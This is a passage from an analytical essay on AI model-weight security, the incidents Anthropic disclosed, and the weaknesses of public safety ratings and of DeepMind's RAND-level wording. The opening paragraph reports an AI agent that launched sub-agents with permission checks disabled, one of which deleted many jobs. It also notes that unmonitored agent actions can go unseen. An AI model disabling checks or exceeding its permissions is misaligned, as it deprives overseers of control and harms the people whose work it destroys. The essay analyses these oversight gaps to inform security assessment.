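One incident shows the effect of incomplete coverage. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion, a sign that an agent quietly copying a file would not have left.

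Anthropic also found that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for dangerous biological questions had blocked nothing for the outside contractors who rate its models. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Until April 2026, the company could have reported in good faith that this safeguard was in place. The filters protect against misuse rather than weight theft, but a single setting could likewise disable both a weight-security control and its monitoring.

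In another incident, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several of Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights. A weight-security rating should exclude their use of the models, but it should count the flaw at a supplier if a similar one could give access to the weights.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing sites from providers whose security varies, and because its models are improving faster than its defenses. It also argues that closing other ways to obtain a model's abilities makes theft more attractive. For example, Anthropic now makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on its models' answers, which is known as distillation, and a rival that gives up on distillation has more reason to steal the weights.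 Criminals similarly changed methods when British banks adopted chip and PIN. A company's risk could therefore rise even if its security checklist stayed the same.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of the news alarming but came away with a moderately more positive view of the company, assuming it had not left out the worst. That is a sensible reaction to a company's honesty. It would be a mistake to use it as a measure of how hard Anthropic's weights are to steal, because disclosing the problems did not make them less serious.

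### Scores for disclosure

Several public ratings measure what companies disclose or promise and combine weight security with many other subjects. In 2023, companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The average score for weight security was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

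The other five therefore averaged about 54 percent, so almost no company scored near the overall figure. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that earned credit under their rubric. A developer with excellent security that it never discusses would get the same zero as one with no security.

The total also lets high scores on other commitments make up for a low score on weight security. OpenAI had the highest total, 83 percent. If weight security counted for one eighth of the total, the average for the eight commitments, a company with full marks on the other seven and zero on weight security would score 87.5 percent, more than OpenAI. This may be acceptable in a study of whether companies generally keep their promises, but the total is unsuitable for choosing a safe place to store model weights.

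*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Its 65 criteria cover identifying, analyzing and treating risks, and governing that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 percent.

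Security measures fall mainly under risk treatment. With 65 criteria, each carries about 1.5 percent of the total on average, so a serious weakness in one part of a security plan can easily have little effect on the overall score. Because a framework is a plan, its score can also overrate a company that describes excellent security but builds it late or badly, or underrate one that guards its weights well but describes this vaguely.

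The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each company's overall grade was an average of its area grades. Weight security was not graded separately, so even very poor weight security could lower the overall grade only through the grade for a broader area. If the six areas count equally, a company that falls from a B to an F in one area loses half a grade point overall.

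AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman graded AI companies' safety practices, also combined weighted categories, one of which was preparation for extreme security. Preparation is different from current security, since a company can prepare well for SL5 and still have an unlisted copy of its weights today. Preparation deserves credit because secure buildings take years to construct, but it should not raise a company's present level.

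Disclosure scores are still useful because outsiders can't check a claim that a company has never made, and a company that expects questions may look harder for its own gaps. But fully disclosing how weights are secured would help thieves. A rating that rewarded every published detail would penalize Anthropic for redacting its six caveats, even though some of those redactions may protect the weights. A fairer rating would credit companies for letting a trusted auditor see the details and for publishing the auditor's conclusion.

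### Google DeepMind and "generally aligned with"

Companies also choose how to describe their own security goals. Google DeepMind recommends protection "generally aligned with" a particular RAND level, meaning that level's goals and principles rather than RAND's benchmark controls. An assessor therefore can't refute the company's claim by finding that one of those controls is missing.

There are good reasons for this wording. RAND describes its benchmarks as guidance and accepts that organizations may reach similar goals in different ways. A company that designs its own chips, servers and data centers may have better options than those on a list written for all developers. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about the controls for the top levels. A company that promised to follow the list exactly might have to buy equipment its own engineers considered useless, or accept a low floor level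 because it had no hidden prefix.

A company could lack one control or 30 and still call itself "generally" aligned, because the word sets no limit. Outsiders therefore have no agreed point at which to object. The company also judges whether its own substitutes are good enough. This is the same conflict of interest that makes outside assessment necessary, and it is worst where a gap would be expensive to fix.

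Anthropic names the attackers it intends to stop, which makes its approach easier to test, at least in principle. A reader can see that it covers corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states a broader aim that includes preventing sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft. RAND's levels for weight theft would measure only part of that aim.

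Testing either company's claim directly would be expensive. RAND's lowest feasibility score covers attacks with up to a 20 percent chance of success. If the true chance were 20 percent, 14 independent operations would all fail only about 4 percent of the time, so 14 failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that the chance is lower. An SL3 attacker can spend up to $1 million on one operation, so a realistic test would cost up to $14 million at SL3, $140 million at SL4, and $14 billion at SL5.

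A red team could save money by starting with a stolen login or an insider's help, and AI tools are making some of the work much faster. But even a cheaper test would need repeating as the company's systems changed. Despite its faults, a list of controls is appealing in large part because an assessor can check it every year.

Google DeepMind could keep its flexibility and still let an outside assessor check its substitutes for RAND's controls. For each control it doesn't use, it could record the substitute, the attackers the substitute is meant to stop and the evidence that it works. The assessor could then accept or reject each substitute, as Australia's assessors do with alternatives to the Essential Eight controls. The record would have to stay confidential, but the company could publish how many substitutes the assessor rejected at each level.
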